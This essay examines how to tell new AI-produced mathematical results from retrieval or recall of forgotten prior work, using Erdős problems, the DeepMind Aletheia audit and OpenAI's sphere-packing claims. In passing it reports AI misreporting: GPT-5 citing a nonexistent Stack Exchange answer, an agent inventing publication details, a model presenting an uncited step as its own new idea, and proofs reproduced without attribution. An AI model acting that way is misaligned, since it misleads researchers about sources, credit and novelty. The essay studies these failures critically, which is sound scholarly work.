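# Telling genuine AI discovery apart from retrieval of obscure prior literature

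## What it means for an AI result to be new

Since late 2025, AI systems have produced many solutions to mathematical problems that public lists mark as unsolved. Some of these solutions were new, but others had been in print for decades, in papers that nobody working on the problem had connected with it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes one case of each kind. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof that he and a friend had obtained from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first time a language model had solved, without help, an open problem posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had answered the question in a 1977 paper. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had refuted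 a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how often a single distance can recur among points in the plane. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, and the refutation used tools from a distant branch of mathematics.

The word "new" runs together three questions about results like these:

1. Is the result already in the prior literature, meaning anything published earlier that contains it, implies it or supplies its main idea?
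2. Did the system get it from there?
3. How much of the idea is new?

### How a language model comes by an answer

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, including scientific papers, by adjusting the numbers until the program predicts the next word or word fragment well. Later training rewards it for, say, correct solutions to exercises. What the model retains is spread across the numbers, not stored as documents that a user could inspect. It may therefore reproduce a famous proof line by line, a rarely printed one in outline, and another not at all. Ordinary use gives no direct way to tell how much of a given proof the model retains.

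A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. A model with no other access to the world cannot have copied a proof that first appeared after its cutoff. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tests models on open problems, relies on this reasoning. At the end of October 2026, the latest published cutoff of any model it had evaluated was June 2026, earlier than any solution to the problems in its collection. The cutoff cannot rule out copying when the proof was published before it, as with a theorem from 1977.

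Many systems can also search the web or an archive of papers while they work. The model can then read papers published after its training cutoff, so the cutoff can't rule out that it found the result in one of them. A search leaves a record of queries and opened pages that an investigator can look for afterwards, but recall from training may leave no trace.

### Five kinds of case

Suppose a database lists it as an open question whether three colours are always enough for a certain family of tilings, and an AI system returns a correct proof that they are. The system could have produced the proof in several ways.

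If the system had web access, found the proof in a scanned 1968 conference volume, and rewrote the argument in modern notation, this is *run-time retrieval*. If it had no web access, but its training text included lecture notes that repeat the 1968 argument and it reproduced that argument without attribution, this is *recall from training*. If the volume survives only on paper in a few libraries, and neither it nor anything derived from it reached the training text, the system must have worked out the proof itself, which is *independent rediscovery*.

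Now suppose the 1968 proof does not exist. A 1975 theorem about maps guarantees that three colours are enough whenever a certain count is even, and a 1990 paper on crystals shows that the count is always even for these tilings. The system is the first to combine the two, so its result is a *recombination*. The remaining possibility is *a result with no precedent*, in which the system defines a quantity unlike anything in print and bases its proof on it.

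| Kind of case | Is the result already in print? | Did the system take it from there? | What is new in the idea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time retrieval | Yes | Yes, while working | Nothing |
| Recall from training | Yes | Yes, through training | Nothing |
| Independent rediscovery | Yes | No | Nothing to the field, though the system had to find it |
| Recombination | Only in parts | The parts, usually | The joining of the parts |
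| No precedent | No | No | The main idea itself |

### The record and the system

Whether a proof was already in print and whether an AI system drew on it are separate questions. A librarian could answer the first from the historical record without examining the system, but the second requires evidence from the system's training text, tools and logs. An old paper that surfaces after an announcement shows that the result was not new, but it leaves open whether the model copied it. Likewise, even perfect evidence that the model did its own work would not show that the result was new. If no earlier version exists, the model had nothing to copy, but a search that finds no earlier version does not prove that none exists.

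*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI that separates the two questions about as clearly as anyone has managed. Bubeck picked a recent paper on gradient descent, the standard method of minimising a function f by repeated steps downhill. Each step replaces the current point x with x − η∇f(x), where ∇f is the slope and η sets the size of the step. The paper studied how large η can be, for a smooth bowl-shaped function, if no step is to reduce f by more than the previous step did. Its first version proved that this condition always holds for η up to 1/L, where L measures how fast the slope can change, and that it can fail for η above 1.75/L. The second version closed the gap by proving that the condition holds for every η up to 1.75/L. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for a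 better bound. After about 17 minutes it produced a proof for 1.5/L, which Bubeck checked and found correct.

GPT-5's result added nothing to knowledge, since the second version of the paper already had the best possible bound. It is more informative about the model, because the evidence suggests that GPT-5 did not retrieve the proof. The paper was too recent for GPT-5's training data, and the proof differs from the published one. Bubeck also read through the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working, and found no web search that could have revealed the second version. He had tested no other paper, so this was not the best of many tries. The idea itself was only modestly new. Bubeck calls the argument a more canonical variant of the proof in the first version, and thinks some experts would have found the improvement within hours.

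In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Google's Gemini model on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. For three of the agent's correct solutions, human auditors later found an earlier solution in the literature. The team classed these three as independent rediscoveries after scanning the reasoning traces to make sure that the agent had not taken its answer directly from the published source. This check can detect retrieval during the run, but it cannot rule out that the model recalled the solutions from training. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have absorbed a solution during training, or through some intermediate text, and they call this danger "subconscious plagiarism".

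In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A schoolchild who works out unaided a theorem that Euclid knew is creative only in the psychological sense. Boden held that this is the sense that matters for understanding how minds work, since who got there first is partly an accident of history. A mathematician who wants to cross a problem off a list needs the historical sense. The psychological sense is hard to apply to a language model, which has been trained on a large share of the published literature and cannot reliably report what that included, while a schoolchild has read few books and can name most of them.

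### What "listed as open" means

Many of the contested cases come from one website, Erdős Problems, so it matters what its labels mean. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started the site in 2023 for his own use. Erdős's questions were scattered over more than a thousand papers, and Bloom found it hard to keep track of which had been answered and which had been forgotten. By 17 October 2026 the site held 1,221 problems. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) counts 576 of them as resolved and 645 as open or unresolved.

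Erdős Problems attaches a disclaimer to its open problems, saying that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and that literature unknown to the owner, Bloom, may solve the problem in part or in full. Feng and colleagues relay a blunter definition, that "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. The label therefore means that a search of unstated length found no solution. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before AI systems had much effect on the list, 111 problems moved from open to solved, and according to Quanta Magazine some of them had been solved years earlier. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that in the autumn of 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the problems into ChatGPT and got back a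 reference to a solution.

Some of these solutions are hard to find even with a careful search. Feng and colleagues trace the answer to problem 1089 to an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering a question of Erdős, so no search for the problem by name would find it.

The label is more reliable for some problems than for others. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them. The question about distances in the plane, however, was famous in its field and had drawn numerous papers and partial results. Every specialist who published on such a problem would have had to miss an existing full solution, whereas for an obscure problem, only Bloom and a few visitors to the site need have missed it.

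### What a Lean check establishes

AI proofs increasingly come with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The author, human or machine, writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that the correctness of a proof that passes no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. This is a large gain for proofs from machines, and from amateurs who cannot follow what the machine wrote.

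A Lean check establishes only that the encoded statement has a proof. People must judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, and the check is valuable only if it is, according to Lean's official manual. A companion tool, Comparator, guards against submissions that quietly alter the theorem by confirming that the proof proves a trusted version of the statement. But somebody has to write the trusted version, and it must be correct, according to the manual.

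Mistakes at this step are common because many of Erdős's questions are ambiguous or misprinted. Problem 741, for example, uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent working with formal proofs refuted part of the problem under one meaning and proved it under another, and that it remains open under a third. In the survey of 700 problems, Feng and colleagues found that 63 of the 200 candidate solutions that human graders could definitely mark right or wrong were technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the question Erdős meant to ask. The solutions were written in ordinary mathematical prose, but Lean would have accepted formal versions of the other 50 if the problem statements had been formalized with the same misreadings.

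A Lean check cannot show whether a result is new. Lean's kernel checks a proof against axioms, not against the literature, so it accepts a proof of Pythagoras' theorem as readily as a proof of something nobody knew. A theorem's absence from Mathlib, Lean's main library, doesn't show that it is new either, because only a tiny part of research mathematics has been written in Lean. Feng and colleagues say that the hardest part of their project was establishing whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question. Lean could not have done either task for them.

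### Contamination as a matter of degree

Whether the literature already contains a result is often less clear-cut than the discussion so far has assumed. In the essay version of a July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complains that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability comes from uncontrolled conditions. Tao lists details that announcements leave out, including the number of attempts, the amount of human help, and "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". In AI evaluation, contamination normally means that the answer to a test question was in the training data, which is a yes-or-no matter, but Tao treats it as a matter of degree.

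The lecture is mainly about the goals of mathematics and does not develop the phrase. Adamczewski and Bloom develop it by describing a spectrum. At one end, somebody has already published the solution, and they take this to mean that it was in the model's training data and the model is repeating it. Towards the other end, the solution applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. The inference at the first end is a little hasty, because a paper can be in print and missing from the training data, as Bubeck's was, and a model might derive a proof afresh even if some version of it was in the training text. The spectrum is therefore better at showing how much of a solution was available beforehand than what the system did with it.

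Several Erdős problems can be placed roughly along this spectrum. Problem 333, the one from Christmas morning, sits at the contaminated end. Problem 652 is a step away. Feng and colleagues know of no earlier solution and count theirs as novel, yet it follows immediately from published theorems. An AI solution was the first to address problem 728 explicitly, but the mathematician Carl Pomerance then released a short note showing that the methods of an earlier paper of his solve it too, as Tao reported at the time. Many AI-assisted solutions fall in this middle range. Tao surveyed them in January 2026 and observed that the fully autonomous ones were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and that in many cases a very similar result, proved by a similar method, was later found in print.

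Who deserves credit for a result also depends on where it falls on the spectrum. Tao endorses the Leiden Declaration, a set of June 2026 recommendations on AI and mathematics, which asks authors to actively try to find the sources that made a new result possible, and to say so in print if they cannot.

Examples at the far end, where a result has no precedent, are hard to name. Even the refutation of the distance conjecture used existing tools from algebraic number theory, and the new part was using them successfully on this problem. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often synthesise known ideas, that a small adjustment everyone had missed may solve a famously hard problem, and that experts can need a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. The same is true of human mathematics, so a standard that counted recombination as retrieval would disqualify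 much of what mathematicians publish.

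## Announced solutions that were already in print

### October 2025: ten "found solutions"

The problem Sawhney gave ChatGPT in October 2025 was number 339. Suppose that every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most r members of some set A. Erdős asked whether the numbers that are sums of exactly r different members of A must then make up a non-vanishing share of all whole numbers. He and Ronald Graham published the question in 1980, in a hundred-page paper with many other questions. About 700 later papers cite that one, so anyone looking for an answer had a lot to read. GPT-5 Pro, given only a screenshot of the problem's web page, named a paper with the solution on its first attempt.

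Sawhney then worked with Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently gone on leave from academia to work for OpenAI. For every problem listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link or screenshot and used a standard prompt to tell it to search online for a full or partial solution, regardless of the site's label. They also used GPT-5 to help filter the replies. They found published solutions that Bloom's site had missed for ten problems, and published partial results on ten more.

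The first announcement, on X, was that the pair had "found solutions" to ten problems listed as open, which could mean that they had located existing solutions or devised new ones. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, repeated the news but called the ten problems "previously unsolved", which makes sense only if the solutions were new. On 17 October Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He wrote that GPT-5 had found references he personally did not know of, and that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. He added that the searches were valuable to the site. Weil deleted his post. Bubeck also deleted a similar post of his own, and then said that GPT-5 had found only solutions that were in the literature.

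Sawhney and Sellke's own account, published a month later in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues, carefully separates retrieved solutions from original work. A chapter on literature search covers the ten problems, whose previously published solutions GPT-5 located. A different chapter covers the one original result of the exercise, an idea from GPT-5 that, along with suggestions from three people on the forum, helped settle problem 848.

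The account also explains how a solution can stay hidden for decades. Problem 515 asks about integrals of a complex function along a path to infinity. The 1984 paper that settles it proves a more general theorem about a different class, subharmonic functions, and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Christian Pommerenke answered problem 1043 in 1961 in a brief comment between two theorems. The review of his paper in MathSciNet, the standard index of mathematical publications, did not mention the comment. Most of the work behind it is in a German paper from 1959. For part of problem 750, GPT-5 had to add a step. A 1982 paper shows that certain graphs contain large pieces whose points fall into two groups with no links inside either group, and GPT-5 observed that the larger group is the kind of set Erdős had asked for.

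Classifying these cases took no forensic work because GPT-5 had supplied references that anyone could open. The only problem was how people described the outcome.

### A proof that came without its source

The same collection contains a harder case, from the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan. They had been curious for years about a kind of error-correcting code built on n points, in which every pair of points has a digit, 0 or 1. A parity check requires that an even number of the pairs in some chosen set have a 1. A clique is a group of two or more points with a 1 on every pair inside the group and a 0 on all other pairs. They wanted to know how many checks it takes to ensure that every clique fails at least one.

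About n random checks are enough, and GPT-5 at first claimed that no smaller number would be. It gave a series of faulty arguments for this, one of which cited a nonexistent Stack Exchange answer. When challenged, it correctly proved a weaker bound, that at least n/2 checks (rounded down) are necessary.

The short proof uses the classical Chevalley–Warning theorem. Let x_v be 1 if point v belongs to the group and 0 if it does not. The number of 1s that a check counts is then the sum of x_u·x_v over the pairs it names, so a clique passes the check when this quadratic polynomial is even. Requiring the group to have an even number of points adds a polynomial of degree 1. The empty group satisfies all these conditions, so by the theorem some other group must satisfy them too if the degrees of the polynomials add up to less than n, the number of variables. With r checks the degrees add up to 2r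 + 1, which is less than n if r is smaller than n/2 rounded down. In that case, a non-empty group with an even number of points, hence at least two, passes every check.

Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without GPT-5, a set of checks that meets this bound exactly. Together with GPT-5's proof of the lower bound, this gave them a complete answer, and they were very excited. Soon afterwards they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. A new query to GPT-5 Pro returned the answer and cited Alon's paper.

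Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 apparently reproduced Alon's proof without recognising its source. This is the most likely explanation, but the identical proofs are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Chevalley–Warning is an obvious theorem to try once the checks are written as quadratic polynomials, so two people working separately could both arrive at it. On other attempts, GPT-5 reached the polynomials but derived only weaker bounds, which could happen whether or not it partly remembered the proof. The later query doesn't settle the matter, since GPT-5 Pro may have found the paper by searching.

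### The winter of 2025–26

After October, people began to announce proofs that AI systems had written. Earlier corrections had explained that a system had only found a paper, but correcting these new announcements required someone to find the paper that the system had not mentioned.

Problem 333, the one from Christmas morning, is the oddest case, because Erdős had answered the question three years before he posed it. In 1980, he and Graham considered sparse sets A, which contain a vanishing share of the whole numbers. They asked whether there is always a set B such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B, and the number of members of B up to N becomes negligible compared with √N. In 1977, Erdős and Donald Newman had proved that for most finite sets A of a given size, no small B will do. Combining such finite sets at widely spaced scales gives an infinite sparse set for which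 the answer is no. The 1977 paper mentions this last step only as a familiar process.

Problem 397 turned out to be an exam question. Write C(m) for the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, so that C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of such numbers, all with different m, to be equal. There are infinitely many, and one family begins

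C(3) · C(4) · C(50) = C(2) · C(6) · C(49).

The general member has k, 2k − 2 and 8k² − 8k + 2 on the left and k − 1, 2k and 8k² − 8k + 1 on the right, and a few lines of algebra confirm it. Google DeepMind's agent found this family in December 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro found it soon after, working with Harmonic's proof-writing system, Aristotle. Then somebody noticed that the question was nearly identical to Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues report that a commenter had called the test problem "too easy". People had discussed the test on a public website since 2012, so the systems may have recalled the solution from training, but they also do elementary algebra of this sort well unaided.

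For problem 897, forum users found an essentially identical solution in the literature. *The story of Erdős problem #1026* describes the solution to that problem as a mixture of existing literature, online collaboration and AI tools, and notes that Erdős's 1975 wording was rather ambiguous. People who interpret an ambiguous question differently can also disagree about which earlier theorem answered it. Feng and colleagues nevertheless count 1026 among the results that people first announced as new and then found to be redundant.

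In January 2026 Neel Somani used an AI model to obtain a proof of Erdős problem 281 that relies on ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems. A forum user called KoishiChan then pointed out that an old theorem of a Professor Rogers immediately reduces the problem to known results. That theorem is obscure; the only other mentions found so far are in papers from 1996, 2007 and 2008, and it does not seem to be online. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper on the DeepMind agent, lists 281 as redundant but notes that the AI proof differs from the earlier one. The same group's paper on the Erdős problems lists 281 as redundant in the text and as a novel AI result in a table. Both entries are defensible, because the AI apparently found a new proof of a result that already followed from published work.

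### The register and its 30 per cent

After the October episode, Tao set up a public register of AI work on the Erdős problems, which provides the nearest thing to a count of such cases. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tallies the register's entries as of 30 June 2026. Three of the register's categories cover work in which the human contribution was "non-significant".

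| State of the literature | Problems |
|---|---|
| Nobody has identified comparable literature | 57 |
| Somebody identified comparable literature afterwards | 24 |
| People knew of comparable literature beforehand | 37 |

Of 81 problems, 24 (just under 30 per cent) had a precedent that came to light only after the AI solution. The 81 exclude 37 problems whose sources were no surprise. Adding those 37 to the total lowers the share to 20 per cent, and counting every problem with a close precedent raises it to 52 per cent. These figures are slightly imprecise because a problem can appear in more than one category.

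These figures don't measure how often AI systems reproduce old results, because the register holds only what people chose to report and doesn't record how many problems they tried. The 24 is too small, since anyone who checks the literature first and finds the answer there will enter it as a literature search (the register has 77 problems under that heading) or not enter it at all. The labels are also provisional. If someone finds an earlier solution in print, a problem moves from the 57 to the 24, and it is unlikely to move back unless that finding was a mistake. Some problems may remain among the 57 only because nobody has looked hard for an earlier solution.

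Other features have the opposite effect. "Comparable" literature can be a similar theorem with a similar proof rather than the same theorem, and as problem 281 shows, an AI system can reach an old answer by a new route. Jiang and colleagues add that the register mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. Still, the 30 per cent figure does show that overlap with older work was common in this period. Anyone who announced an AI solution to an Erdős problem in early 2026 should not have treated an unknown precedent as a remote possibility.

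### The Google DeepMind audit

The survey of 700 problems by Feng and colleagues is better evidence than the register, because it began with a fixed list and accounts for the failures. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team ran its agent, Aletheia, on every problem then listed as open. Aletheia, which includes a component that checks draft solutions in ordinary mathematical language, returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians who were mostly not specialists in the relevant areas removed the clear failures, and a smaller group of experts examined the rest. Of the 212 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed, 63 were technically correct, and the graders could not reach a definite verdict on 12. Of the 63 correct answers, 13 addressed the question Erdős had meant.

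The first version of the paper, from January 2026, sorted the 13 into five that seemed new, three independent rediscoveries and five literature identifications, in which Aletheia's answer rested on a published solution that it cited. In one literature identification, for problem 992, Aletheia correctly cited a 1994 paper and explained at length why that paper answered the question. In another, for half of problem 1105, it cited a manuscript that Bloom's page already mentioned and invented publication details for it.

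For problem 333, the AI presented the 1977 argument and mentioned Erdős and Newman only in the last line, where it cited their paper. Without that citation, the answer would have looked like an original proof.

Nine results once seemed new. That number fell to five before the paper appeared, as the team searched the literature and showed the solutions privately to outside experts, and then to four after publication. Feng and colleagues say every reduction came from working out what was already in the literature, and none from a mathematical error. Their revised version of 5 February 2026 lists four new results, four rediscoveries and five literature identifications, and the longer March paper repeats those figures. Jiang and colleagues, whose survey runs to October 2026, still report five new results.

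Five of nine apparently new results turned out not to be new. Of the eight problems that Aletheia solved without citing an existing solution, four already had one. Both shares are well above the register's 30 per cent. A likely reason is that this team had strong incentives to look carefully and searched harder than most people who post on a forum. But both samples are tiny, and they cover one model from November 2025 and the problems that were easy enough for it to solve.

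The four remaining solutions are modest too. Two answer only one part of a problem, and the solution to 652 follows immediately from published theorems. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four would make a research paper on its own, and they consider only 1051 slightly non-trivial. They also find it plausible that people discovered such solutions years ago but didn't think them worth publishing.

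### Scanning the logs

For each rediscovery, the team checked the agent's reasoning log for signs that the agent had taken the answer from the earlier source.

| Problem | Earlier source | Likeness | What the log showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 397 | Chinese selection test, 2012 | Essentially identical | No sign of direct copying |
| 659 | Blog post by Adam Sheffer, 2014 | Essentially the same result, though the post leaves one configuration of points unexamined | Agent did not open the post |
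| 935 | Forum comment by Wouter van Doorn, 20 November 2025 | Same construction | Agent did not open the page |
| 1089 | Remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai | Same answer | Agent did not open the paper, but mentioned its sequel many times |

Problem 935 has the best evidence of the four and was the last to stop being counted as a new result. It concerns the "powerful part" of a number, which is what remains after removing every prime that divides the number only once. Erdős asked whether the powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2), divided by n², can be arbitrarily large. Aletheia used a classical equation to produce numbers n for which n and n + 1 both equal their powerful parts, so those two factors alone contribute more than n². It then showed how to choose n so that the square of an arbitrarily large prime divides n + 2. After the paper appeared, van Doorn pointed out that he had posted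 the same construction on the page for Problem 367. The agent's log contained no visit to that page, and the comment was posted after the underlying model's training cutoff, so the agent had no evident way of getting the idea from van Doorn.

This rules out one source but not the older ones. Feng and colleagues describe the argument as well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise, and its first half is standard in the literature. An agent could have learned that half in training and worked out the rest itself.

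Problem 1089 is to find how many points one can place in a space of many dimensions before a given number of different distances becomes unavoidable. Aletheia took one half of its proof from a 1983 paper by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton, which it cited. That paper is the sequel to a 1981 paper in which Bannai and Bannai had already noted the answer, and the two have almost the same bibliographic details. The result meets the team's definition of an independent rediscovery because the log contains no visit to the 1981 paper, but the team still calls it "a very likely case" of subconscious plagiarism.

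The phrase implies no intent, and GPT-5's proof about cliques would probably be another instance. The danger is hard to test for. Someone has to find the earlier source before they can search a log for its title or web page, and a source that influenced the model during training may not appear in the log at all. Another DeepMind model proved a strengthened form of problem 75 by essentially the argument of a 1982 paper. Even with the logs, the team had difficulty determining whether the model had rediscovered the proof or reproduced it.

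In the March paper, Feng and colleagues also report running Gemini Deep Think, the reasoning system underlying Aletheia, on the same 13 problems without the agent's additional machinery. It solved eight, including all four rediscoveries but only one of the five literature identifications. That one was problem 333, where a system can give the proof as well as cite it. So Deep Think seems to have been able to produce the rediscovered proofs, though it mostly failed when the task was to locate the right paper. This is slight evidence against run-time retrieval as the explanation for the four rediscoveries, but not against recall from training, which would have helped Deep Think equally.

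### Results that have held up

For some announced solutions, nobody has found an earlier one. Problem 728 was the first that the forum recognised as solved autonomously by an AI system with no prior solution. Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle on 4 January 2026, ten days after the mishap over problem 333. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the problem was vaguely worded and that forum users at first judged the proof to be only a partial answer. A further attempt addressed the intended question. KoishiChan, who had already found prior literature for other announced solutions, searched for an earlier solution and found none. That record makes the failed search stronger evidence than one by a casual visitor. In November 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still described 728 as a problem that had been open, though it was minor and yielded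 to known methods. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work, and the note by Pomerance supports this.

Problem 1196 is a considerably stronger case. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no member divides another. In the spring of 2026 an amateur obtained a proof from ChatGPT. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi had posed the problem about sixty years earlier, and specialists had made partial progress. A reader shared the prompt in pr337h4m's discussion thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. It included instructions not to search the internet and to look for a novel and creative argument. The model worked for 80 minutes. If it obeyed the instruction not to search, it did not retrieve a proof at run time, but it could still have drawn on literature in its training data.

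Better evidence came from how experts received the proof. Bloom wondered whether it was the first AI proof fit for "the Book", Erdős's imaginary volume in which God keeps the perfect proof of every theorem. Tao wrote that it had brought out a tighter connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes than the literature had made explicit, although one could see hints and precursors in hindsight. On Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #858*, a forum user later presented work on that problem as the cleanest application of the ideas from 1196. The technique started to spread only after an AI system had used it, which suggests that specialists did not have it before. If it had been in a standard reference, somebody would probably have applied it to 858 already.

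The refutation of the distance conjecture, problem 90 on Bloom's list, has stood since 20 May 2026. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) includes both 90 and 1196 in a table of 50 AI-assisted results on published conjectures, and warns that such results may later prove to overlap with prior work. The warning is fair in general, but it applies more strongly to some results in the table than to others.

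### Does earlier expert attention show that a result is new?

The usual argument for trusting the result on problem 90 is that specialists worked on the problem for eighty years and would have known if somebody had solved it.

Specialists can all miss a published solution because they do not search independently. They read the same journals, follow the same citations and use the same words, so whatever hides a paper from one of them tends to hide it from the rest. Ten people who look for integrals of complex functions may all miss a paper about subharmonic ones. If ten specialists did search independently, each with an even chance of finding a forgotten solution, they would all miss it only about once in a thousand times, and their not knowing of a solution would be strong evidence that it was new.

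Mathematicians can work on an Erdős problem without knowing that its solution is already in print. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and mentioned it to fellow students as a beautiful question before he found that Szemerédi had solved it in a 1976 paper, "On a problem of P. Erdős". Problem 707 is a more worrying case because it was hardly obscure, and Erdős had offered $1,000 for its solution. Feng and colleagues point out that it is disproved by an example Marshall Hall gave in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. No AI system had a part in that discovery. Tao observed that the people who had looked at problem 281 seemed to be mainly experts in probabilistic combinatorics and covering congruences, which turned out to be the wrong fields, so their attention was little evidence that the problem was unsolved.

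A narrower form of the argument, based on partial results, still holds. If a problem has a long series of papers with partial results, each paper had an author with a strong motive to find out whether the full answer existed, and usually a referee who knew the area. Someone who finds a problem appealing on a website has much less reason to check.

Failed attempts by capable people also suggest that a problem is hard, and a hard problem is less likely to have a forgotten solution. Most of the overlooked solutions were easy for someone with the right background, such as a comment between two theorems or an exam question. Feng and colleagues find that human results are very rarely redundant in this way. They suggest that this happens so often with AI work on the Erdős problems because the solutions were too simple to attract attention when a person first found them. Hall's example shows that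 a problem can carry a prize and still be easy, so fame alone doesn't establish difficulty.

A published refutation of the distance conjecture would probably have been noticed. The conjecture had drawn numerous papers with partial results, and most mathematicians believed it, so a refutation would have contradicted what specialists took for granted. Probably few people were looking for one, which makes it less likely that someone had found one and not pursued it. Expert attention cannot rule out an unnoticed implication, however. The announced refutation relies on algebraic number theory, which people who study distances between points have little reason to read, and an old theorem there might have come closer to the answer than any geometer realised.

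## New theorems built on uncited work

A proof of a new theorem can still take an important step from an earlier paper. Because the theorem itself is not in print, searching for it will not reveal this, and somebody has to recognise the step.

Mathematicians reported two such cases among ten results that OpenAI published at the start of August 2026. An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, had found the arguments. OpenAI put the computing cost at roughly $2,000 in its announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Staff then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also wrote a Lean proof of each result. The critics objected to how OpenAI had treated earlier work in the announcement and in the documents released with it, chiefly a paper of nearly 250 pages with the same title. They did not say that the theorems were false or already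 known.

### A better bound for packing balls

The sphere packing problem is to find the largest share of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. In three dimensions the maximum is about 74 per cent. In a thousand dimensions it is tiny and nobody knows its value, so mathematicians try to prove upper bounds. In 1978 Kabatiansky and Levenshtein proved that in d dimensions, for large d, the share is at most about 2^(−0.5991d). Nobody improved the exponent until OpenAI's proof, which replaces 0.5991 with 0.6044. In 1,000 dimensions this lowers the bound by a factor of about 40, ignoring factors that change more slowly with d.

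The proof uses a method published by Gorbachev in 2000 and by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies in 2003. The method limits how many balls of diameter 1 can be packed per unit volume, given that any two centres are at least 1 apart. It uses a function f that is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and whose Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves, is never negative. For each centre, the method adds up f over the displacements to every centre, including itself. Only the zero displacement can contribute a positive amount, so each total is at most f(0). The condition on f̂ forces the average of these totals to be at least f̂(0) times the number of centres per unit volume. There are therefore at most f(0)/f̂(0) balls per unit volume. Every suitable f gives an upper bound, and the difficulty is finding the f that gives the lowest one.

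OpenAI's proof shows that the best bound this method can give shrinks like (√(e/2π))^d, or about 0.658^d. Cohn and four colleagues had conjectured this rate in 2020, as OpenAI acknowledges in the paper.

The disputed step is a change of variables. One may assume that f depends only on the distance r from the origin. The Fourier transform of such a function is an awkward integral involving Bessel functions, but it becomes simple after a Mellin transform, Mf(z) = ∫ f(r) r^(z−1) dr, taken over all r from zero to infinity:

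Mf̂(z) = π^(d/2 − z) · [Γ(z/2) / Γ((d − z)/2)] · Mf(d − z).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Apart from the explicit factor in front, taking the Fourier transform now amounts to replacing z with d − z. OpenAI's proof uses this identity both to construct functions that come close to the conjectured rate and to show that no function can beat it.

Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, recognised the step. In a statement dated 3 August, *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026), Miller wrote that the Mellin transform of Cohn–Elkies functions already appeared prominently in Section 5 of a 2016 paper he had co-written, which OpenAI had not cited. He complained that a companion document, in which the model describes how it reached each proof, presented this step as the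 first new idea. OpenAI's paper includes the identity among the preliminaries, citing standard reference works and making no claim to originality. Both documents should have cited the 2016 paper, but only the companion document makes the false claim of novelty that Miller describes.

Miller was sure that OpenAI had trained its models on the 2016 paper, and asked what else could explain the similarity between the passages. The paper had been freely available for ten years, so the training text very probably included it. But the Mellin transform is a natural tool for an integral whose kernel depends only on the product of two distances, and a mathematician starting from the same formulas could think of using it unaided. Similarly, the obvious tool for GPT-5's proof about cliques was also the one in the earlier paper. Closely matching wording or layout would be better evidence of copying than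 a shared method.

The reference was easy to find, regardless of what the model had already learned. When Miller searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", the 2016 paper was the first result. An hour later, OpenAI's own document ranked above it.

### A group that is not sofic

In mathematics, a group is a collection of reversible operations that can be performed one after another, such as the rotations of a cube or the shuffles of a pack of cards. A group is *sofic* if shuffles of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy. The whole numbers under addition are an easy example of a sofic group. Let "add 1" be one step around a clock face with n hours. If n is large enough, all sums of moderate size come out right, even though there are infinitely many whole numbers.

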